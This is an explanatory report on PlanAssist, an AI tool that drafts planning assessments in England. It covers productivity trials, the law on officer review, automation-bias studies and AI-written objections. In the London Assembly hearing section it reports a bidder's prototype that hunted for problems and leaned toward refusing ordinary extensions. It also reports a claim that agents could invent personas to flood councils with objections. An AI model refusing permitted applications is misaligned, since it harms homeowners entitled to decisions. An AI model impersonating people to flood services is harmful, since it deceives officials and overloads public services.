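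According to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), the ministry then provided £45,000 to try the tool with five more authorities of different sizes, using different consultation platforms, to see whether they got the same speed, accuracy and quality.

i.AI has a similar tool called Consult, which sorts consultation responses into themes. In i.AI's *Insights*, a collection of its evaluations, the largest test involved 125 reviewers and over 85,000 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses and took 19 seconds to review each one. As with a low override rate, that could reflect either accuracy or hasty reviewing. In a smaller trial with 800 responses, officials identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report.

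### Civil servants' time savings with Copilot

The largest government trial of an AI assistant tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and answers questions inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* covers 20,000 staff who had licences in late 2024. According to Werner (2025), in *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which is about 6% of a working day.

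The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). It also ran its own evaluation, which compared what staff reported with what they did when timed.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) estimated time savings from diaries that staff kept for a week. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. Analysts then adjusted the savings for outputs that nobody used and for tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. Separately, six Copilot users and five colleagues without it were observed doing assigned tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used the tool.

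| Task | Diary saving, as reported | Diary saving, adjusted | Observed time with / without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Data analysis | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |

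According to the diaries, Copilot saved 12 minutes per email, but in the observed sessions it saved only 13 seconds. For data analysis, even the adjusted diaries show a saving of over half an hour, but the observed users were slower with Copilot and made more mistakes. With only 11 people, differences in skill could account for much of this, and the observed tasks were shorter than many real ones. Still, the presentation task shows why trials should measure accuracy as well as time. Copilot users finished it 42% sooner but scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for their colleagues without Copilot.

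The best result in the table was for summarising reports, where Copilot users were 70% faster and more accurate. This is mildly encouraging for PlanAssist, which does a lot of summarising. But it is weak evidence about checking a drawing against a design guide, which is a different kind of task.

Self-reported savings can be wrong because staff have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and because enthusiasts may be more likely to reply. Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those had volunteered for the pilot, although volunteers were no more satisfied than staff chosen at random. Usage data offers a rough check. The department's staff averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to match the cross-government average saving of 26 minutes a day. A saving that large is plausible for summarising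 a long report but not for most emails.

Even when staff do save time, they may not get more work done. Some used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. However, measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so it collected little data that could have shown an effect.

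Planning departments can check for such an effect more easily than most government offices, because they can count the applications each officer decides.

### Which gains lasted

The saving from BOPS has held up best. It was 45% in early tests and 40% in live pilots a year later, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks. But the software has spread slowly. Digital Land's *BOPS* shows only Lambeth, Camden, Medway and Barnet as adopters, although it reports that 22 authorities have their data ready. With so few users, nobody yet knows whether an average council would save as much.

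PlanX has not grown much either. MHCLG counted 18 authorities using it in December 2024 and 16 in March 2026, although the ministry may have changed how it counts them. MHCLG's *Transforming planning with PlanX and new funding to help local planning authorities* (2026) announced a year's funding for 23 more authorities. Each must put at least one service live and supply monitoring data.

i.AI announced in October 2025 that it was retiring its chat assistant, Redbox, although the tool had served over 6,000 civil servants. The published results for Extract come from testing and the first few weeks of use, which is too early to know whether the estimated saving of about half will last. The Copilot pilots ran for about three months. Use at the Department for Business and Trade stayed fairly steady over that time, with 64% of licence holders active in an average week, but this doesn't prove that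 the saving was steady too.

The most convincing lasting gain is a small one in Camden. Residents there can use PlanX to find out whether they need planning permission, and the council has closed its duty planner service, in which an officer answered such questions. The council no longer staffs that service, so the saving in officers' hours is clear without a survey.

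## Law and experiments on human review of AI recommendations

The UK government's main safeguard against mistakes by PlanAssist is the planning officer. In June the government promised that a qualified officer would review and approve every assessment before any decision. No statute specifies how thorough that review must be. The relevant legal duties come from planning and local government law written on the assumption that people write the assessments, and from data protection rules that Parliament relaxed in 2025.

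### The officer must make the decision

Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council pass its decisions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. Software isn't on the list, so PlanAssist can't lawfully grant or refuse permission. It can write a draft, provided an officer makes the decision. The 2026 delegation regulations protect the officer's discretion over householder cases, so a council probably couldn't tell its officers to follow every PlanAssist recommendation in which they see no obvious mistake.

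Section 70(2) of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 requires the decision-maker to have regard to the development plan and any other "material considerations", meaning anything relevant in planning terms. Courts rarely interfere with the weight an officer gives each consideration, but they check that the officer really considered it.

In *Manby v LB Hackney* (July 2026), the High Court judge Russen considered a rear and roof extension in east London that two officers had approved under delegated powers. Under the council's design guide, all extensions should comply with the 45-degree rule, and the neighbour at number 89 had objected that this one didn't. The applicant claimed in the design statement that it did, but the supporting drawing showed compliance only for number 85, the house on the other side. In the report, the officer repeated the guide's wording about the rule and then found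 the effect on neighbours acceptable. The case officer later told the court that she hadn't visited the site, didn't recall doing any calculation, and couldn't remember whether she had believed the extension complied.

The judge quashed the permission. According to Solicitors Journal's *R (Manby) v Hackney*, he held that mentioning a rule is not the same as taking it into account. To apply the rule, the officers needed to locate the centre of the nearest relevant window at number 89, which nobody did. They had also failed to make reasonable enquiries and to give adequate reasons. The case officer argued that the breach was minor and that permission was highly likely anyway, but the judge refused to make that planning judgement for the council.

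AI played no part in the case, but language models are very good at writing the kind of paragraph that was at fault in Hackney, one that quotes the rule and moves smoothly to a plausible conclusion. An officer who signed such a paragraph without checking it would be just as open to legal challenge. But PlanAssist could also have prevented the mistake by measuring the angle at number 89 and recording the result.

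Other errors by unaided officers also look preventable by software. A resident brought a claim against Dorset, one of the three pilot councils, alleging that it had never passed his objection to its planning officers. The council didn't contest the claim and a judge quashed the permission, as Local Government Lawyer's *Judge quashes planning permission for residential extension* reports. In a case about a farm in East Hertfordshire, the judge doubted whether the officer "was even aware" of the protective designations around the site, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes farm planning approval over failure to consider ancient woodland* (2025).

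### Reasons and equality

Article 35 of the Development Management Procedure Order 2015 requires the council to give full reasons for a refusal and for every condition. MHCLG Digital's *Building a data model for planning decisions* (2026) lists this article among the main legal sources for what a decision notice must contain. For approvals, the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014 require a written record of the officer's decision and the reasons for it.

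An officer can adopt reasons that someone else drafted. In *Manby*, the judge treated the reasons as belonging to both officers because both had signed the report. An officer who signs PlanAssist's draft presumably takes responsibility for its reasoning in the same way. But if the officer never considered the reasons, the record misstates how the council reached its decision, and a neighbour would find that very hard to prove.

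Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires councils to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A draft that treats an application for a disabled relative's ground-floor bedroom as an ordinary extension leaves out something the officer must consider.

The duty can also apply to the choice of software. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. Bias is less obvious in planning, but an AI summary could easily give more weight to a well-written objection than to a badly written one making the same point. DSIT told suppliers to avoid bias in the tool's outputs, but councils would need to see test results to be confident that the supplier had done so.

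### When human involvement is meaningful

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article generally prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. The new articles mostly allow such decisions with safeguards, and took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. People affected must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a disabled relative's medical details.

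A decision counts as fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, sets out what that means in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- review the case while there is still time to change the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
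- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks, and expects a record of what the reviewer did. A council that fully checked one PlanAssist draft in ten and signed the rest would fail the test on the other nine. MHCLG's long-term aim of near-instant processing would also be hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless the officer did the review before the comment period ended and only the final step was instant.

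It isn't clear whether these rules cover planning decisions. The ICO counts approving or refusing a permit as a legal effect, which suggests that they do. But the rules apply only to decisions about a person that involve evaluating personal information, and planning permission normally attaches to the land, whoever owns it. A neighbour would find it even harder to rely on the rules, because the application is someone else's. Planning law gives firmer protection because it still requires an officer, whereas data protection law now allows many fully automated decisions.

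The details could change, because ministers can define "meaningful" involvement in secondary legislation, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in the summer of 2026. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final version was expected later that year, with a statutory code to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

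In its tender, DSIT asks for a clear audit trail, rather than just a signature, to show that the officer made the decision and reviewed the supporting information. However, no log can prove that the officer read it carefully.

### What councils must disclose

The Planning Inspectorate first issued guidance on AI in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026, according to RICS Land Journal. The current version, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, allows AI if whoever submits the material takes responsibility for its accuracy, a condition it calls the "golden rule". Anyone who deliberately uses AI, other than a spellchecker, to draft, substantially rewrite, summarise or analyse text must say so and describe the checks they made. Improper use could count as unreasonable behaviour, for which an inspector can order a party to pay costs.

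The guidance requires councils to say clearly when they use AI tools. If they summarise neighbours' comments with AI, they must also send the inspector the originals. The Inspectorate is concerned that a summary could leave out a material consideration, such as the pear tree mentioned near the end of the second neighbour's letter in the earlier example.

One of the sample declarations, written for a planning agent, states that AI "was not used to formulate professional planning judgements". A council officer who had started from PlanAssist's recommendation would find it hard to sign that. The wording is only an example, but the Inspectorate may soon need another for officers who agreed with an AI recommendation after checking it.

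These rules cover only the Inspectorate's cases, so a homeowner who gets permission and their neighbours may never learn from them that AI drafted the report. Longwall, in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, suggests extending the Inspectorate's approach to ordinary applications, mainly to make objectors take responsibility for AI-written comments. If the government did that, it would be odd to exempt the council's own use of AI.

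Central government departments must publish transparency records for their algorithmic tools, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do so. Digital Land's *A note on the technology* explains that Extract's developers considered it exempt because it doesn't assist a decision with public effect. PlanAssist does assist such a decision, and a central department owns it. The government doesn't appear to have published a record under either of the tool's names. The beta on live applications would be an obvious time to publish one.

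### Cases where reviewers missed AI errors

No court appears to have quashed an English planning decision because of an error by a council's AI tool. But in documented cases, officials have relied on legal authorities that don't exist, and one of those cases involved a second reviewer.

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment three times. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision. The child's lawyers discovered the problem after the service disclosed the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory"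 but found that the error hadn't affected the outcome.

A parole board in Tasmania banned a woman from asserting her innocence in the media, relying partly on a document prepared by its secretary. The state later accepted that the document cited legal authorities that AI had probably invented, and a court declared the conditions invalid, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). The restrictions had lasted nearly two years.

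*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's list of British incidents, reached 100 entries in October. It attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and its breakdown by court has no separate planning category, so it does not provide an error rate for councils.

Invented citations are among the easier errors for PlanAssist's developers to prevent, because software can check whether a cited policy exists. Neighbours' letters could still contain fabricated material. The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that some AI-written comments contain invented policy or case law. A summary that accurately repeats an objector's false claim could mislead the officer. PlanAssist could run the same check on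 policies and cases cited in the letters.

### How well professionals review AI advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people and explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An officer who accepts a misread depth of 2.8 metres makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks an unflagged slope makes an error of omission.

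Most of the good experiments are in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both got correct advice, the errors lowered the second group's score on the other three by about 23 points (2 × 11.6). All the doctors had previously completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

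The trial fairly closely resembles the use of PlanAssist, because professionals read fluent text from a language model and could ignore it. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The cases also involved no real patients, and half the advice given to one group was wrong. Errors should be much rarer in real use, which would reduce the overall harm but also give reviewers less reason to stay alert.

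In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested how accurately 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure with and without AI. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 2.9 percentage points higher with an ordinary AI model, and 11.3 points lower with a deliberately biased one. Adding visual explanations of what the biased model had relied on reduced the fall only to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites this trial and a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

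This is a reason not to rely on PlanAssist's written reasoning as a safeguard, but its citations are more promising. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can check a quoted policy in seconds, and could check a 45-degree line drawn on the plan almost as quickly. But checking whether an approval from 2019 is a fair precedent takes nearly as long as finding and assessing it from scratch.

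*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), by Rosbach and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved overall performance, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon an initially correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The task is a bit like reading dimensions from a drawing, so the finding is mildly reassuring about busy planning officers. However, working under pressure for a few minutes in an experiment is very different from having 40 cases waiting all year.

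The trial closest to an official's real work involved bail decisions in Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, analysed an experiment that randomly varied whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so the judge apparently didn't just follow it. This is encouraging about experienced officials who are legally responsible for a decision. But the algorithm gave only a score and a recommendation, while PlanAssist drafts the whole report, so an officer has more to gain by accepting its output.

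The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their normal work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. Planning officers are experts doing their normal work, so they will probably do better than the online participants, though the doctors in Pakistan were also experts.

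The most practical remedy for PlanAssist seems to be having officers record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It may also preserve most of the AI's benefit. In a trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own diagnosis first averaged 82%, and those using conventional resources averaged 75%. The gap between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant.

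After the site visit, an officer could record a view in a couple of minutes. The order matters because a recommendation seen first can act as an anchor, pulling the officer's judgement towards it. A green "Recommended Approval" stamp, like the one in GadgetBond's image, would be a strong anchor if an officer saw it first. The Camden New Journal reported that the prototype leaned towards refusal, so anchoring could hurt homeowners as well as neighbours.

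### If 4% of drafts contain a serious error

If 4% of PlanAssist's drafts contained an error serious enough to make the decision wrong or unlawful, and officers caught three-quarters of these errors (both figures are invented), 1% of decisions would still be affected. Across a year's 151,900 householder decisions, that would be about 1,500.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often unaided officers make serious errors, and nobody seems to have measured this. *Manby* and the Dorset and East Hertfordshire cases show that such errors happen but not how often, because few neighbours can afford to go to court. If unaided officers make serious errors in a share *u* of decisions and the tool makes them in a share *e* of drafts, officers must catch at least 1 − *u*/*e* of the tool's errors to do as well as before. This assumes that officers add no new errors while editing.

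| Unaided officers' serious error rate (assumed) | Share of the tool's errors officers must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 3% | 25% |

If unaided officers are wrong 2% of the time, PlanAssist improves decisions even with fairly mediocre review, but if they are wrong only 0.5% of the time, the review has to be very good for PlanAssist to improve decisions.

The average catch rate also doesn't show which types of error officers miss. Suppose that three-quarters of serious errors are visible in the draft, such as a misquoted policy, and officers catch 90% of those. The rest are omissions, such as a policy that wasn't retrieved, and officers catch 30% of those. The overall catch rate is 75%, but omissions make up 70% of the errors officers miss. Citations and audit trails mostly help with visible errors, while a site visit is a better way to find what is missing.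 Councils would be wrong to treat PlanAssist's time savings as a reason to cut visits.

A second review catches fewer errors than it would if it were independent of the first. A team leader who independently caught three-quarters of the errors the first officer missed would reduce the final error rate from 1% to 0.25%. But in Hackney and at the Crown Prosecution Service, a second person approved the decision without correcting the problem. Reviewers may check a tidy report less carefully when a colleague has already signed it.

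Improving the tool may not reduce the final error rate as much as expected. If the tool's error rate fell from 4% to 2%, but officers became less careful and caught only half of the errors, errors would still affect 1% of decisions.

### Measuring whether the review works

DSIT's intended outcomes for the contract include officers being "confident in using the tool", but do not set a target for the share of errors they should catch. Confidence is a poor measure of how well officers catch errors, since an officer who trusts the tool too much will also report being confident.

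Override rates are useful only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. An independent panel could assess a random sample of cases without seeing either the tool's recommendation or the officer's decision. The council could then calculate how often officers overrode bad recommendations and how often they overrode good ones. A low overall override rate is fine if officers overrode most of the bad recommendations.

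Testers could measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, such as a wrong depth, an outdated policy or a missing objection, in drafts for past cases. They could run these drafts in the simulation environment that DSIT required, so that no faulty decision reached a homeowner. Officers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. If officers caught 75 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be roughly 66% to 83%. With 20 errors, it would be about twice as wide. Testers should also report results separately for visible errors and omissions.

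Another group of officers should assess the same applications without PlanAssist, to provide the missing error rate for unaided work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a large experiment with a similar design. A machine learning conference randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one, and the researchers compared reviews of the same 940 papers.

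To measure anchoring, testers could take borderline applications and give half the officers a draft recommending approval and the other half an equally well-written draft recommending refusal. If 70% of the first group approved and only 45% of the second did, the recommendation alone would have changed a quarter of the decisions. Testers could repeat the exercise with officers who record a provisional view before seeing the draft.

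These tests need repeating, because officers may become better at spotting the tool's typical mistakes or may gradually stop looking. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing experiments for this situation. The beta is due to last 12 months, long enough to test officers in their first month, halfway through and at the end. If the catch rate falls while assessment gets faster, some of the time saved comes from weaker review.

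## Testimony from planners, councils and critics

The only PlanAssist users who have commented publicly are a small number of unnamed planning officers whom MHCLG cited in June, a few weeks into the trial. The other supporters mostly work for councils that are testing the tool or want faster decisions. Critics have mainly dealt with other AI systems or with objections that residents wrote using AI.

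### Supporters

MHCLG's unnamed testers said the tool made their jobs more satisfying because it left them more time for the meaningful parts of their work. That could change if councils respond to the faster pace by giving officers more cases. If each case takes half as long and an officer's caseload doubles, the officer will spend much of the day checking AI drafts, which may be no more rewarding than looking up policies.

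Two senior figures at Barnet have publicly supported the tool, though neither said they had used it. Naisha Polaine, the council's executive director for growth, said in the UK government's June press release that it could gather information, make a provisional assessment and draft "the foundations of a report". She expected the time saved to contribute significantly to the borough's housebuilding targets. That is optimistic, because the applications the tool handles so far add no homes. Councillor Ross Houston called Barnet's planning department one of the busiest in the country and said the tool "could significantly reduce" processing times.

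Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, told MHCLG that 80% of practices had suffered significant delays because of planning backlogs and that over 10% had abandoned projects. He welcomed the government's "willingness to experiment" with AI, provided that architects and planners kept "critical human oversight", but he didn't claim that the tool worked.

Other organisations were even less specific. In the same press release, the Planning Officers Society and the Digital Task Force for Planning praised Extract, and an association of council directors welcomed digital technology in general. The Planning Inspectorate said it was following the work closely. None of them vouched for the assessment tool, understandably, since the trial was only about six weeks old.

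### Professional bodies, unions and residents' groups

The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the professional body for planners, published advice on AI in March 2025, seven months before the PlanAssist competition opened. The advice left members to decide how, when and whether to use AI, according to Specification Online's *RTPI releases best practice advice for planners working with AI* (2025).

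*Are we consulting with people?*, a later post by Quartermain on the institute's website, goes further. Quartermain chairs the RTPI's South West region and is head of research at the property technology company LandTech. He asks who controls an AI tool, for what purpose and how openly, though he doesn't discuss PlanAssist. PlanAssist does fairly well on control, because the government owns the planning-specific parts, but less well on openness, because so little about the trial is public.

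Neither UNISON, which researched planning vacancies, nor the GMB union seems to have taken a public position on PlanAssist. The GMB, which represents staff in MPs' offices, says that some offices' caseloads have at least doubled and that AI hasn't lightened the work, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Guardian report. Planning officers might have the same experience if AI brings in work faster than PlanAssist reduces it.

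Residents' groups have also been fairly quiet about the tool. In *AI tool to halve planning decision times* (2026), London Forum told the capital's amenity and civic societies about the tests in Barnet and Camden but took no position. According to its *AI & Data centres*, the forum had already held a meeting in April on how civic societies could use AI themselves, with examples from planning.

The rules that now leave home extensions to officers have drawn more open opposition. On 10 September, seven weeks before they took effect, the London Assembly agreed a motion asking the mayor to work with councils to lobby against them (London Assembly, *Protect Councillor 'call-in' powers for local decisions*, 2026). The motion was about councillors' powers, not AI, but people who distrust decisions by a single officer may be no happier when software drafts the officer's report.

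### The London Assembly hearings

The Assembly's planning and regeneration committee is also investigating AI (London Assembly, *How is AI being used in planning in London?*, 2026). Osley reported in detail on its October hearing. None of the witnesses Osley quotes said they had used PlanAssist.

Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, gave evidence about one of the bidders for the government's contract. The company had commissioned him to advise it. He described it only as "California-based" and said its prototype had processed "three or four applications", using data that he thought came from Islington and Camden.

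Kiely said that when he led a team he could tell which officer had written a report, and that this prototype also had a "personality". He said it looked for a problem and, when it found one, treated it as grounds for refusal. When he raised this, the company told him, "Oh, it will learn."

Kiely did not say that this system became PlanAssist. Google is based in California, but so are many other AI companies, and 35 suppliers entered the competition.

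Results from even a few applications can be informative. Councils approve about 90% of householder applications, so a tool that refused one in ten at random would refuse four out of four only once in 10,000 tries. If the prototype refused four out of four ordinary home extensions, chance would be a very poor explanation. But it isn't clear from Osley's report how many applications the prototype refused, what they were for or what the councils had decided. The company may also have chosen difficult cases.

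Kiely mainly criticised the reasoning, and an experienced planner can spot faulty reasoning from a few reports. If a tool refuses every extension that fails the 45-degree test without weighing the harm, its reasoning is faulty, even if some of its refusals are right.

The company's reply was too casual. A language model doesn't normally learn from a planner's criticism unless developers change its instructions or train it further. Developers could probably correct a bias towards refusal, but they might overcorrect, and appeals wouldn't reveal a bias towards approval.

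Kiely's remark about recognising officers' reports suggests that human officers have leanings too, but a strict officer affects only their own cases. The government plans to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, according to Osley, so any leaning in the finished tool could affect decisions across the country.

Lauren Andres, a planning professor at University College London, warned that AI could favour people with better access to technology and AI skills, who would be "able to influence the algorithm". For example, a resident who knows how the tool summarises letters could put their main objection under a clear heading.

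Software can help reveal some of this inequality. MHCLG says the tool tested in Greater Cambridge can map where consultation comments come from, so officers can see which areas they have heard little from. This is useful for a local plan but wouldn't help much with a rear extension, which affects only a few households.

Developers are already using AI to predict planning decisions. Chris de Gruben, head of property at the consultancy Artefact, said the firm had built "virtual planning committees" for every local authority, which model what individual councillors care about. A developer can enter a scheme and see the likely decision. Applicants with access to a close copy of PlanAssist could similarly revise their drawings until it recommended approval. That would improve some designs but also reward applicants who found gaps in the tool's checks.

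Benali Hamdache, a Green member of the Assembly and an Islington councillor, pointed out that some planning data is far more sensitive than the details of a loft conversion. He gave the example of Islington's search for Gypsy, Roma and Traveller sites. PlanAssist doesn't currently do that kind of work, and a tool that performs well on extensions could be unsuitable for it.

In late November, the committee was due to hear from Theo Blackwell, City Hall's chief digital officer, and planners from Barnet, Lambeth, Ealing and Greenwich. The London Assembly confirmed on 25 November that the investigation would continue, but no account of what the four boroughs said seems to be public yet. Barnet's evidence would be the most valuable, because its officers have tested PlanAssist. Lambeth is one of the twelve councils joining the trial. Ealing and Greenwich are not taking part, so their planners could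 describe how councils manage without the tool.

### How residents use AI to object

A general chatbot can write an objection for a resident in minutes. Kiely asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to object to a neighbour building a house at the end of their garden. Each produced four or five pages that sounded good but were, he said, "complete rubbish".

Some websites sell a more specialised service. Objector, launched in late 2025, searches an application uploaded by a resident for grounds to object and ranks them by likely impact. For £45 the resident gets letters, speeches and video. Pinsent Masons' *Planning system 'must keep pace' with increased AI use* reports that the company uses two AI systems and cross-checks their results to limit errors. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter, according to The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*.

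Objector's co-founder, Hannah George, says it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants. She has a product to sell, but her argument is good. Applicants have long been able to pay for professional help that most neighbours couldn't afford, and £45 is much cheaper than a consultant. Andres's concern is also reasonable, since AI can narrow the gap between residents and developers and still leave residents who don't use it well further behind those who do.

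AI can also change what people object to. Longwall describes a resident who opposed a scheme for 160 homes and accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a draft based on their own concerns, the resident asked if there was anything to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative effect of development, none of which the resident had mentioned. Some of these points may have been valid, but officers consult neighbours mainly to learn what local people know, and they can't learn that from a chatbot's generic list.

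### How many there are and what they cost

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single Manchester application in 2025. Longwall reports that one Midlands resident sent over 500 emails about a housing scheme, including an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement.

National evidence is weaker. The best study is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, in which Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or a credible outside source blamed AI for a surge. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

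The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate. The method probably also misses cases, because it relies on officials noticing AI use and mentioning it publicly. The English planning example they highlight is consultation on local plans, not on individual applications, and Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* cites the same example.

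AI-written objections are probably a small problem for the applications PlanAssist handles now, because most of the vivid examples involve new housing and a home extension usually attracts comments from only a few neighbours. Reading two five-page letters instead of two short ones might take an officer an extra quarter of an hour. The problem would be much more serious if the government extended the tool to larger schemes.

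People also now have less reason to object in bulk to extensions, because councillors have had no vote on ordinary householder applications since 31 October. Repeating a valid point doesn't give it more weight in planning law, but Duck notes in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (2026) that large numbers of objections carry political weight with councillors.

At the hearing, Andrew Boff, an independent Assembly Member, said that councils had always dealt with petitions and asked whether this was "like complaining about the weather". Kiely replied, "This all costs money."

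Boff is right that mass objections are not new. Nissa Shahid, who leads digital work in town planning at the engineering firm Arup, told the committee that opponents of a scheme used to send in copies of a shared template letter. An officer can quickly recognise those copies, but if AI words every letter differently, the officer has to read each one to see whether it contains anything new. Assuming three minutes per letter, one officer would need about 79 hours, or roughly two working weeks, to read the Manchester objections.

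### Whether summaries help or invite more

Software that groups similar comments could greatly reduce this work. If it let an officer check each of the 1,588 objections in 30 seconds, the total time would fall to about 13 hours. Shahid named Greater Cambridge as a place where the public was flooding the system. Officers there have already tried a model that summarises comments in minutes.

People who work with councils disagree about whether AI will solve the problem. Sarbjit Bakhshi, of the London Office of Technology and Innovation, expects no increase in councils' costs if they also use AI agents to cut their own administration. Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, told Peters that using AI to respond "doesn't necessarily work", but she was talking about complaints to councils generally, many of which need an individual answer. Planning officers don't normally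 have to answer each objector, so summaries should be more useful to them.

Kiely told objectors not to bombard planning departments, because officers would just put the material into an AI system and get "ten bullet points". He warned that the result would be a "battle of the AI bots". De Gruben said he could build agents that invent personas and submit objections, and that this would "100 per cent happen". But Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of AI agents using government websites by themselves. In almost all their cases, people used AI to write the text and submitted it by hand.

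Summaries may discourage objectors from flooding a council with letters that repeat one point, but encourage them to flood it with different points. If a thousand letters making the same point become one bullet, sending the other 999 achieves very little, so objectors do better to raise as many different points as possible. Suppose 200 letters contain six distinct points and an officer needs ten minutes to check each point, or an hour in total. If AI helps the objectors find 40 points, the same 200 letters take nearly seven hours, however well the tool groups them. A summarising tool therefore saves the most time when objectors repeat each other.

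Councils could instead limit what people submit. The LGA guidelines for AI platforms recommend 800 to 1,000 words for comments on a planning application and advise against encouraging automated mass submissions, but platforms can ignore this advice. Some councils are considering word limits of their own. Iain Gilbey, a planning expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons, would have councils accept comments only if the writers declare whether they used AI, but this would depend on people telling the truth.

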